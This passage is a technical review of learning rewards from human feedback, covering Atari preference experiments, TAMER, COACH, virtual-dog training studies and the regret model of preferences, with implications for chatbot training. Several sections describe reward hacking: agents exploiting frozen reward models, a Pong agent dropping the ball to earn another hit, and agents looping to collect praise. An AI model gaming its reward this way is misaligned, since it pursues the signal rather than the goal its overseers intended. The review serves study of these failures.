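They say even less about Beamrider. They think human labels did better there "probably because of implicit reward shaping by the human", but don't identify what the evaluators rewarded. DQN agents did badly in the game compared with A3C agents, so there was plenty of room for a better reward to help.

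### Shaping, mistakes or chance

Human labels might also have done worse because people make mistakes. The researchers estimated that between 5% and 10% of the human labels were wrong. To test the effect of such errors, they corrupted synthetic labels at various rates. Errors at the human rate made little difference in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. They therefore attribute the failure in that game partly to labeling errors and partly to the punishment of deaths.

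Montezuma's Revenge is probably sensitive to random errors because its rewards are sparse. Most pairs of clips contain no points, so a program labels them ties, and the few remaining labels carry most of the information. Random errors are a much weaker explanation for the results in Pong and Breakout.

The 5–10% figure is hard to interpret because the researchers don't explain how they separated mistakes from deliberate judgments. If a mistake means any disagreement with the game's score, some of the "mistakes" were shaping. This matters because random slips partly cancel out as labels accumulate, but a consistent preference for safety or for hitting the ball does not. As in 2017, the reward model allowed for some random answers, enough to cover about 5% wrong labels.

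Chance is harder to rule out because each human condition had only one run, compared with three for each synthetic condition. Breakout scores varied especially widely, depending on whether the agent discovered tunnelling, so a single poor run in that game is weak evidence.

The reward models provide better evidence. The researchers plotted the learned reward against the game's score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. In Enduro, rewards fitted to human labels tracked the score well, especially over long stretches. In Qbert, they matched the score over long stretches, but over short ones they didn't reflect small differences, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. The pattern was similar in Hero.

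Harmless shaping would also pass this test, because potential-based rewards mostly cancel over a long stretch while the points keep adding up. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the human reward models failed to align with the score, and the researchers report no recovery over longer stretches. This makes bad luck during the agent's training a less convincing explanation. However, the comparison favours the synthetic labels, because the researchers plotted the best synthetic run against the only human run, and the synthetic reward models also had the benefit of automatic labels.

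The case that shaping did harm is fairly good for Pong and Breakout, where the researchers identify a specific wrong incentive and random errors do little damage. It is weaker for Montezuma's Revenge, where label errors could account for much of the failure. For Beamrider, the case that shaping helped rests on one run and a guess about what caused its result.

### Freezing the reward model

The researchers also tested whether a finished reward model could train a new agent. For each game, they froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train an agent from scratch. In no game did the new agent do significantly better than agents trained alongside their reward models, even though its reward model was fully trained from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found loopholes in the reward model that made the predicted reward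 rise dramatically while the game's score fell.

These reward models came from synthetic labels, so human shaping did not create the loopholes. Ibarz and colleagues trace some of them to imprecise timing. The learned reward matches the score less closely over short intervals, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives slightly early or late. If the model starts giving reward just before the agent picks up a key, for example, the agent may get more reward by staying near the key than by taking it. The same imprecise timing may have helped the simulated robots in 2017, by rewarding the movements that came before a success.

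The 2018 system's reward model may have made things worse because it was a single network, whereas the 2017 system averaged several. McKinney and colleagues later compared the two designs in a small simulated world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. Single networks sometimes wrongly assigned high rewards to the rarely visited outer room, and many new agents trained on them earned almost no real reward. With an average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The researchers caution that averaging may not work as well on larger problems.

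Ibarz and colleagues reply that continued labelling can close loopholes. Once an agent starts exploiting the reward, evaluators see clips of the exploit and their new labels lower its reward. Reward hacking persisted only when the reward model was frozen. During normal training, scores sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also argues for continued feedback, but calls the exploitation of reward models "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling" because nobody knows whether better models can overcome it in practice.

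Later experiments support part of this reply. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that starts with a faulty hand-written reward and repeatedly compares the resulting behaviour with that of a reference policy. When the reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the reward for the worse behaviour rather than raise it for the better one. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, it matched or beat methods that learned a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons.

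Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated labelling with small language models. The gap between the learned reward and the true one shrank over four rounds, but improvements levelled off after about three, and some exploitation remained. Policies that had heavily exploited the reward were hard to correct with better rewards, so restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable approach.

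In both studies, a program generated the labels from a fixed objective. New labels of this kind can correct a reward model that has learned the objective incorrectly, but neither study could test what happens when the evaluators themselves want something slightly different. That was the case in Pong and Breakout, where people kept labelling during training and the wrong incentive persisted.

People continued to label clips about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps, while synthetic labels arrived every 100,000 steps. An agent trained on human labels therefore had more time to settle into a bad habit between corrections. Faster labelling might not have been enough, because to correct the Pong agent, an evaluator had to see that it was dropping the ball to get the next hit. A 1.7-second clip could easily show the hit without the drop, and evaluators were told to judge only what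 the clip showed.

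## Praise and punishment: what trainers mean by feedback

The Pong agent that dropped the ball to earn another hit had found a positive reward cycle in its evaluators' judgments. Researchers already knew this problem from an older training method in which a person watches the agent and sends praise or punishment as it acts, usually by pressing a key. Agents trained in the obvious way, by treating these signals as rewards to maximize, often end up repeating the same loop of actions.

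Live feedback also shows more directly what people reward. A trainer who presses the praise key is usually responding to something the agent has just done. A comparison covers a whole clip, so we can only guess which part of it decided the rater's choice.

### The loops that trainers create

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, had 39 people train virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dogs were supposed to start in the bottom left corner, follow a path up the left side and along the top, and enter a house in the top right corner. The other four tiles were a garden the dogs were not allowed to enter. Each participant saw 24 moves, each by a different dog, and responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to a few treats (1).

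Suppose a dog walks up, up and right along the path, then down through the garden and left to where it began. A trainer who praises every correct step and scolds every wrong one will praise it four times, since leaving the garden is correct, and scold it twice. The dog gains 1 point per lap without having to enter the house. The participants' actual responses to these six steps totaled +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39.

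*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed these data and added several experiments. It found two main styles of training. Fifteen people praised correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 praised almost any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, so a dog could earn praise for ever by pacing back and forth. Most of those 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so they had probably understood the goal. Most participants also knew that dogs would accept some scolding to get more praise, since 35 of the 39 said a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing.

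To test whether people would remove the loops once they saw a dog improve, the researchers had 37 people train a single dog programmed to get better over several days whatever the feedback. On the last day it walked the six-step loop, and the average total was still +0.67. In a longer version, the dog did the task perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. The total was +0.19, not significantly different from zero, but people still praised the correct steps along the path.

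The strongest evidence comes from three experiments, each with 180 people, in which the learners responded to feedback. Some learners maximised it as reward. Others treated it as evidence of what the trainer wanted, considering many possible target behaviours and favouring those that would explain the trainer's praise and punishment. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the second kind consistently went on to enter the house. The reward maximisers circled or paced, and their trainers did not respond by cutting the rewards for intermediate steps. The better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the worse people did at training it. A simulated trainer that gave a large reward for reaching the house and punished backward steps succeeded with every learner, so the task itself was teachable.

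Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward and punishment to communicate. Praise means "that was the right step", and the trainer expects the learner to work out the rest. The experiments clearly show that people don't design incentives for a reward maximiser, but they are less conclusive about communication, because someone who never thought to add up the rewards around a loop would behave the same way. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create such loops by mistake. Some support for their view comes from the receiving end of punishment. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a message to work as well as a harmful one.

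The design of a learner hardly depends on which explanation is right. People praise intermediate steps generously, which is shaping, but they subtract less than a potential function would when the learner retreats, so a learner can't safely add up their signals as reward.

### TAMER: acting on feedback without looking ahead

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced one solution before these experiments, called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how the trainer will respond to action a in state s. When feedback h arrives, the agent adjusts the function to reduce the error h − Ĥ(s, a). If no feedback arrives, it leaves the function unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

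TAMER doesn't add up future feedback, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor to zero. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before judging it. The feedback is therefore closer to a statement of the action's value than to a reward, and an agent that also added up future feedback would count those effects twice.

TAMER avoids the loop through the garden because it compares only the immediate feedback for each action. On the tile next to the house, going in earns treats (+1) and stepping down into the garden earns a scolding (−0.5), so TAMER goes in. A reward maximiser accepts the scolding to collect the praise further round the loop. Comparing immediate feedback gives less protection when trainers praise every step on the path, because a step back may then look as good as a step forward.

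People often respond too late for their feedback to match a single action. In fast tasks, TAMER therefore spreads each piece of feedback over the actions from the previous fraction of a second, giving more weight to those the trainer was probably reacting to.

In Tetris, agents taught by nine trainers cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. The best methods that learned from the game's own score eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they did not improve in their first 100 games or more. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach the agent anything more. Knox and Stone also tried Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. On average, TAMER agents did better than a standard learner for the first five attempts and about equally well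 after that. In both tasks, human feedback helped most at the beginning, as we would expect if it works as reward shaping.

### What happens when the agent looks further ahead

An agent that ignores the future learns which action earns approval in each state, but not the goal those actions serve. If something blocks its usual route, it can't use the goal to find another. Knox and Stone therefore tested whether agents could look further ahead in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

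Researchers took the feedback models of 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car, and used each model as the reward for a new agent. With no discounting, all 19 agents failed to reach the goal within the 400 steps allowed, the worst possible result. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of them failed. The agents were still learning, since they collected more predicted human reward with no discounting than when they were trained to maximize only the next step's reward. The five agents that the researchers watched were all moving in loops.

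This happens because people give more praise than punishment. When Knox and Stone added up the feedback from 46 trainers in earlier experiments, they found that 45 had given more positive reward than negative. At a discount factor of 0.99, a loop that brings an average reward of 0.5 per step is worth 50, and a trainer whose largest single reward is 1 can't make finishing the task worth that much.

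These 19 people were training an agent that did not look ahead, and might have given different feedback to one that did. But the people in Ho and colleagues' interactive experiments trained agents that looked ahead, and did not adapt their feedback. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found a similar mismatch. It proved that a teacher who knew exactly how each learner worked could teach a family of learners with different discount factors and learning rates equally fast. Human teachers did fairly well when the learner had a low discount factor and a high learning rate, but still fell short of the ideal teacher.

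Looking ahead is especially risky when reaching the goal ends the episode, because the praise ends too. If the dog in the garden instead went straight back to the start after entering the house, finishing would earn more reward per step than looping. Three praises and a treat over four steps average 0.63 per step, while the loop through the garden averages 0.17. MacGlashan and colleagues note that later work by Knox and Stone got agents to plan ahead with human feedback, but only with a model of the environment and special treatment of endings. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013), the surplus of praise also caused trouble in tasks that never end when agents mostly updated their estimates for nearby states.

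### The same step, praised and then punished

TAMER assumes that a trainer's response to an action depends only on the action and the state. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow tile as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

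The dog then made three trips, and participants responded to every step on a scale from −50 to 50. On the first two trips it behaved as described. On the third it took the detour in every group, so all participants saw the same first step from the same tile, and only the dog's earlier behavior differed.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean response to the step | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
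| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Responses varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 25, but the difference between the bad dog and each of the others was statistically clear.

The alright dog did exactly what it had done before, so a trainer who judged only improvement would have given it about zero. But it got the lowest average of the three, although the difference from the good dog was not significant. Perhaps people were annoyed that two rounds of feedback had changed nothing. The experiment shows that a dog's history can reverse the sign of the feedback, but not that people measure improvement precisely.

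### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles an action's advantage under the agent's current policy, that is, how much better the action is than what the agent usually does.

For example, an agent might have three actions in one state, worth 0, 1 and 3 in future reward, and already behave well everywhere else. The value of the state is the average of the three numbers, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. The feedback for each action is its worth minus that average.

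| What the agent does now | Value of the state | Feedback for the worst action | Feedback for the middling action | Feedback for the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always the worst | 0 | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| Worst and best equally often | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Nearly always the best | 3 | −3 | −2 | 0 |

The trainer praises the middling action when the agent is a beginner and punishes it once the agent has improved. If the agent is moving from the worst action directly to the best, the trainer switches from praise to punishment when the agent picks the best action a third of the time, because the state is then worth 1. MacGlashan and colleagues call this strategy policy shaping: the trainer rewards a flawed action while it is an improvement and punishes it once the agent can do better. This gives the agent a direction for improvement even when its behaviour is far from right.

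The table shows two other strategies that animal trainers use. In the first, diminishing returns, praise for the best action falls from 3 to 0 as the agent adopts it, so the trainer does not have to keep praising a learned habit and training can fade out without a formal end. The second, differential feedback, varies the size of the feedback with how much the action matters. A beginner gets three times as much praise for the best action as for the middling one, which directs the agent to the most important changes first.

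Real trainers' feedback only partly matches the advantage. The people who trained a single dog for Ho and colleagues reduced their praise as it improved. But after seven perfect days, the advantage of a correct step would have been zero, and they still rewarded it with about 0.4 on a scale that ended at 1. Trainers who gave exact advantages would also have stopped rewarding a dog for going in circles. Human feedback seems to lie between a fixed label for each action and a true advantage.

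### COACH: feedback that changes the policy directly

If feedback is an advantage, an agent can learn from it without predicting it or adding it up. MacGlashan and colleagues used this idea to build an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans).

Suppose adjustable parameters determine the probability π(s, a) that the agent takes action a in state s. Let ρ be the agent's expected return. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, gives the direction in which to change the parameters so that ρ rises fastest:

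∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a).

Here d(s) is how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted, and ∇π(s, a) is the change in the parameters that would make action a more likely. Following the formula means making each action more likely in proportion to its value.

The agent can't try every action at once, so it has to learn from one at a time. After taking action a and receiving feedback f, COACH makes the update

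change in parameters = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where α is a small step size. The division by π(s, a) corrects for the fact that the agent takes some actions more often than others. Averaged over the actions it might take in state s, the update is

α Σₐ π(s, a) × f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a) = α Σₐ f ∇π(s, a).

If the feedback equals Q(s, a), this matches the theorem. If it equals the advantage, the sum changes by −V(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a), which is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1. Feedback equal to the advantage therefore pushes the policy in the right direction on average, and with suitable step sizes the agent converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

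By the same argument, COACH can tolerate some of the generosity that ruins reward maximisers. A trainer who adds the same amount of praise to every action in a state leaves the average update unchanged, so generosity does harm only if it favours some actions over others.

Ordinary actor-critic algorithms estimate the advantage with a second learned function, the critic. The critic computes r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the same expression as a potential-based shaped reward with V as the potential. In COACH, the trainer's feedback replaces the critic's estimate.

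### The robot test

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a game controller to send +1, +4 or −1. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, COACH applied each signal to the robot's action about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that. The +4 signal covered actions much further back, so the trainer could use it to reward a whole sequence.

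The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. Three were simple responses to a pink ball, such as following it or backing away. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away, did the same with a cylinder, and then put out both objects, so that the robot went back and forth between them. For the fifth, the trainer taught it to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and rewarded the whole trip. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball to lead it.

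TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but not the two combined ones, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. In one demonstration, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and then to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this once, it drove forward.

This happens because TAMER treats feedback as a number to predict. If its estimates are 4 for staying and 3 for driving forward, a single reward of 1 for staying might lower that estimate to 2.5, and driving forward would then have the higher estimate. A trainer who gradually gives less praise for a learned behaviour would therefore be teaching a TAMER agent to abandon it. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

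That demonstration is convincing because the cause is clear, but the wider comparison is weaker. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew which strategies COACH was designed for, and the results are qualitative. TAMER also had no way to reward a long sequence of actions, so its failure to learn when the trainer used the ball as a lure is weak evidence about whether feedback depends on the policy.

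### When old feedback becomes wrong

To give an exact advantage, a trainer would have to know how likely the agent is to take each action, but in practice the trainer can only estimate this by watching. In the dog experiments of Ho and colleagues, people's ratings of the dog's ability closely followed its true ability, with an average correlation of 0.95, but their ratings of how much it had improved since the day before correlated with the truth at only 0.44. The task was a grid of nine tiles with one correct route. Judging what a complex agent usually does from a few samples of its behaviour must be much harder.

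Feedback that depends on the current policy also goes out of date. In the three-action example, the correct feedback for the middling action is +1 at the beginning, but −2 once the agent has learned the best action. If the agent stored the old +1 and learned from it again, it would be pushed back towards the middling action. A model fitted to feedback from all of training would mix the two judgments and could match neither stage. In 2009, Knox and Stone already suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, and called the trainer's feedback a "moving target". They designed TAMER to keep updating its predictions for this reason, though, as happened with the robot, updating can cause forgetting.

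Most systems no longer use live praise and punishment. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that comparisons have become so common that many people equate learning from human feedback with learning from preferences. Comparisons avoid part of the problem because the value of the state cancels out. In every row of the three-action table, the best action gets 3 − 1 = 2 more than the middling one. A vote for the best action over the middling one therefore stays correct as the agent improves, provided both start from the same state and the agent's later behaviour doesn't change. If two clips start in different states, the state values don't cancel, so a vote between them can still depend on what the evaluator expects of the agent.

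## Comparisons of clips: judging decisions or results

Christiano and colleagues assume that the evaluator prefers whichever clip contains more reward. W. Bradley Knox, who developed TAMER with Peter Stone, and several groups of colleagues have argued that people instead prefer the clip that contains better decisions. If they are right, ordinary comparisons produce a strongly shaped reward even when nobody intends to shape it.

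### Two models of a vote

Christiano and colleagues' formula is called the partial return model, because the probability of a vote depends only on the clips' partial returns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed the regret model as an alternative. The regret of a step is the future reward the agent gives up by taking action a instead of the best action, V*(s) − Q*(s, a). This is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. A clip's regret is the sum over its steps, and the predicted probability of a vote is

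P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(−regret₁) / (exp(−regret₁) + exp(−regret₂)).

In the main example, an agent moves on a grid and loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps away from the goal, and in the other it takes two steps towards it.

| Clip | Reward at each step | Partial return | Optimal advantage at each step | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps away from the goal | −1, −1 | −2 | −2, −2 | 4 |
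| Two steps towards the goal | −1, −1 | −2 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A step away from the goal has an advantage of −2 because the agent wastes that step and needs another to undo it. The partial return model predicts that people will split evenly between the two clips. The regret model predicts that 98% will choose the clip in which the agent approaches the goal.

When actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the values of the states in the middle of a clip cancel, just as potentials do:

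regret = V*(first state) − (partial return + V*(last state)).

The regret model counts both the reward in the clip and how much the agent's position has improved. If two clips start in the same state and both run to the end of the task, the two models make the same prediction. In practice their predictions differ because evaluators usually see only a second or two of behaviour.

The partial return and regret models also differ when luck is involved. Under the partial return model, people should prefer a clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket to a clip of someone keeping the money. They should prefer the opposite under the regret model, because buying the ticket was a bad decision even though it won.

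### A delivery game with human evaluators

To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught a game to participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. In the game, a delivery van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. It earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. Each move costs 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, coins add 1, and roadblocks subtract 1. The instructions presented these rewards as dollars.

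After driving the van themselves, participants each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 votes from 50 people.

Each model's score is its average loss on votes it had not been fitted to. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. The partial return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the actual vote. The regret model therefore fits better but still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

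A second, more direct test held the difference in partial return between the two clips constant. People still tended to favour the clip in which the van's position had improved more, so they were not just adding up the dollars in each clip.

The regret model also needed fewer votes to learn a good reward. With roughly 20 to 90 votes, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model did. With about 180 votes or more, both always succeeded. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial return model. Without those comparisons, that model produced policies worse than random driving.

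This is good evidence that people look beyond the reward in a clip, but it comes from one small game in which participants knew the exact reward for everything on the map. However, the researchers had deliberately made the best route hard to see from most positions, which should have counted against the regret model.

### An advantage mistaken for a reward

Most systems still fit rewards with the partial return model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyzes what these systems learn if people judge by regret instead.

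The standard method fits a number to each step so that the sums over the clips predict the votes. With the same loss, it recovers rewards if the votes depend on sums of rewards, or optimal advantages if they depend on sums of optimal advantages. The system then gives these numbers to the agent as its reward.

Using exact optimal advantages as the reward gives the same optimal policies as the true reward, whatever discount factor the agent uses. No optimal advantage is above 0, so the agent's total reward can never exceed 0, and it reaches 0 only if the agent always chooses a best action.

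The mistaken reward equals the original reward plus a potential-based shaping term whose potential is the optimal value V*. This partly answers the worry that the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover learned rewards. MacGlashan and colleagues proposed measuring actions against the agent's current policy. The optimal advantage measures them against the best policy, so old votes stay valid as the agent improves.

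In Enduro, this would explain why votes for closing in on the next car helped. The contractors would have been reporting that the agent was driving well, and the fitting method would have turned those reports into immediate reward. But this explanation can't account for synthetic labels slightly beating the true reward on the robot tasks, because the program that made those labels compared partial returns.

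Knox and colleagues tested how using advantages as rewards affects learning on 100 randomly generated grid tasks similar to the delivery game. They fitted an advantage function to 100,000 simulated votes per task, then trained agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. Agents learned faster with either the fitted or the exact advantage as their reward than with the true reward.

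Part of the reason is that the agents' value estimates started at zero, which is already the correct value for every best action when the reward is the exact advantage. The agents only had to learn which actions were worse. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the researchers had tuned the algorithm's settings on ten of the fitted advantage functions. A regret model generated all the votes, without errors, so the experiment shows what would follow if people judged by regret but is not evidence that they do.

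Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) point out in the published version of the paper that reinforcement learning is unnecessary here. An agent that simply took the action with the highest fitted advantage did better than all the agents that learned by trial and error.

### The missing constant

The argument so far depends on the best action in every state having a fitted value of exactly 0. Comparisons of equal-length clips can't guarantee this, because adding a constant such as 0.2 to every step's reward leaves the predicted votes unchanged.

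In the corridor, with its discount factor of 0.9, this constant is enough to ruin the agent. The optimal advantages there were 0 for finishing, −0.19 for stepping back and 0 for returning. With 0.2 added, finishing brings 0.2 and ends the episode. Stepping back brings 0.01 and returning brings 0.2, so the return from looping for ever is

(0.01 + 0.9 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.81) = 1.0.

| Reward used in training | Return from finishing | Return from looping for ever |
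|---|---|---|
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −1 |
| Optimal advantage plus 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Any constant above about 0.11 makes looping the better choice. The dog trainers' generous praise had a similar effect, but here the problem can arise even if the evaluators' votes are perfect. A negative constant instead encourages the agent to end the episode early, even by failing.

The same problem affects votes based on partial return. Knox and colleagues note that in the grid where each step gives a reward of −1, a learned reward of +1 per step would fit such votes equally well, and the agent would then avoid the goal for as long as possible.

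Normalizing the learned reward to average zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, is wrong for a fitted advantage. Optimal advantages are never positive, so raising their average to zero gives the best actions positive values. The shift is larger when the behaviour in the sample is worse.

The constant does no harm if every episode has the same length, because every policy then collects it the same number of times. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be one reason researchers so often fix episode length. The constant also does no harm if the agent just takes the action with the highest fitted value, since adding 0.2 to every option leaves their order unchanged. TAMER agents choose their actions this way.

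For tasks that can end at different times, the researchers suggest letting some clips continue past the end of the task, with the agent waiting in a final state where every step earns zero reward. In the corridor, one two-step clip might show the agent entering the goal and then waiting, while another shows it stepping back and returning. The advantages add up to 0 and −0.19, so an evaluator judging by regret will tend to prefer the first clip. If the learned reward adds an extra 0.2 to every step except waiting, the totals become 0.2 and 0.21, which favours the second clip, so the evaluator's preference for the first is evidence against the added constant.

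In 30 grid tasks, agents that used the fitted advantage as a reward did poorly without such clips and much better with them. Adding the clips moved the highest fitted advantage in each state closer to zero, but not all the way.

To find out when the remaining error mattered, the researchers ran 1,080 comparisons on 90 grids of three to ten cells. They compared agents that maximised the fitted advantage as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest advantage. They hypothesised that the outcome would depend on the most rewarding loop. If its total reward is positive, a reward maximiser will never end the episode, which is right for some tasks but very bad for others. If every loop has a negative total, it will always end the episode.

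The two kinds of agent performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of them the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal. This is convincing evidence about how the failure works, but little can be inferred from such small grids about how often it would happen in a larger task. The researchers could not explain what determines the sign of the best loop, so a designer can't count on getting the right sign.

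### What this means for language models

To train chatbots such as ChatGPT, companies have had evaluators compare or rank responses to the same prompt, and used these judgments to train a reward model that scores responses. Each response counts as a single action, so a clip is one step long. Training then treats each response as a complete task, which is equivalent to a discount factor of zero, even though the conversation may continue for many turns.

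If the scores are rewards, Knox and colleagues see no good reason to ignore the later turns. A response that asks a useful question might receive little reward itself but lead to a much better answer. If the scores are optimal advantages, choosing the highest-scoring response is correct, because the evaluator has already taken the rest of the conversation into account. Knox and Stone had defended TAMER in much the same way. In slides about the paper, Knox, Stone and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that annotators judge by regret and that engineers apply the regret model without knowing it.

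This explanation makes sense of a common practice, but it doesn't show that the practice works for this reason. Both interpretations lead to the same algorithm, so the algorithm's success isn't evidence for one over the other. Choosing between them requires knowing whether evaluators consider later turns when they judge a response, which the delivery game can't show.

Comparisons of responses to the same prompt determine the scores only up to an arbitrary added constant for each prompt. These constants don't affect which response is best, but they would matter if engineers used the scores as rewards and added them up over a whole conversation.

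*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the regret model to reasoning language models, arguing that people judge unfinished behaviour by imagining how it will continue.

### Changing how people judge

If the way people vote doesn't match the model used to interpret their votes, a designer can change the model or try to change how people vote. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests the second approach in the delivery game. Each experiment compared people encouraged to judge by partial return, people encouraged to judge by regret, and a control group.

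In the first experiment, with about 40 people per group, participants saw each clip's partial return or regret. Their votes shifted towards agreeing with whichever number they saw, even though nobody told them to use it. A real system couldn't show these numbers, because calculating either one requires the true reward.

The second experiment trained people to calculate either partial return or regret themselves, with ten people per group. This also changed their votes in the intended direction. But when people trained on the delivery game then judged a different game, only the partial return training clearly affected their votes. The researchers suspect that calculating regret was too tiring. They also note that untrained people already followed the regret model more closely than people trained in partial return followed the partial return model.

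The third experiment changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while others were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about outcomes moved votes slightly but significantly towards partial return, while the decision-making question made no significant difference, perhaps because people were already judging that way. With nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

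In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only the actions they saw in the clip, which may have pushed them towards comparing clips by partial return. If so, the contractors' votes may have contained less shaping than people would naturally provide.

Getting evaluators to follow a preference model more closely did not always produce better rewards. People trained in partial return followed that model more closely than the control group, but the rewards fitted to their votes led to worse driving in the delivery game. The researchers attribute this to the partial return model's failure to identify the reward in tasks that can end at different times. Training people in regret did improve results when the researchers fitted the regret model to their votes.

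### When evaluators don't know the best policy

A weakness of the regret model is that exact regret depends on the optimal policy, but in practice evaluators have to estimate how good a position is, and they can be wrong.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example of how an evaluator's false belief can lead a learning system to infer the wrong reward. A robot is looking for treasure on the right side of a grid, and the evaluator wrongly believes that leaving by the left edge brings the robot back on the right. The evaluator therefore prefers a clip in which the robot goes left. If the learning system has a correct model of the grid and is designed on the assumption that the evaluator shares it, the system will infer that the left edge itself is rewarding.

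They propose scoring each clip by its bootstrapped return:

score = partial return + V(last state),

where V is the evaluator's own estimate of the reward still to come. The system fits the rewards and V together, without assuming that V is correct. In effect, this separates the two roles of feedback, because the rewards specify the goal while V records the evaluator's beliefs about how to reach it. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under their assumptions, the fitted rewards express the evaluator's goal even if the beliefs are false.

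They tested this on a five-by-five grid with two simulated evaluators, one modeled as believing the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons for reasonable accuracy. That is nearly three times as many as Christiano and colleagues collected from people for an Atari game.

A wrong estimate isn't always harmful under the standard method either. Suppose both clips start in the same state and the evaluator compares their bootstrapped returns. The standard method can match these votes with a reward of r + V(s′) − V(s) for each step. Without discounting, this is potential-based shaping with V as the potential, so even a wrong V leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as V is zero once the task has ended and the fitting adds no constant. But Marklund and Van Roy show that the standard method generally fails to recover the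 right goal when the clips start in different states.

The protection also requires evaluators to penalize losing a good position as much as they reward gaining it, which the evaluators in Pong evidently did not do.

Evaluators may also have a particular agent in mind. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the optimal policy in the regret model with the policy the evaluator expects the agent to follow after training. Its example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if the trained car will sometimes swerve, a preference for that road could lead it to drive off the cliff.

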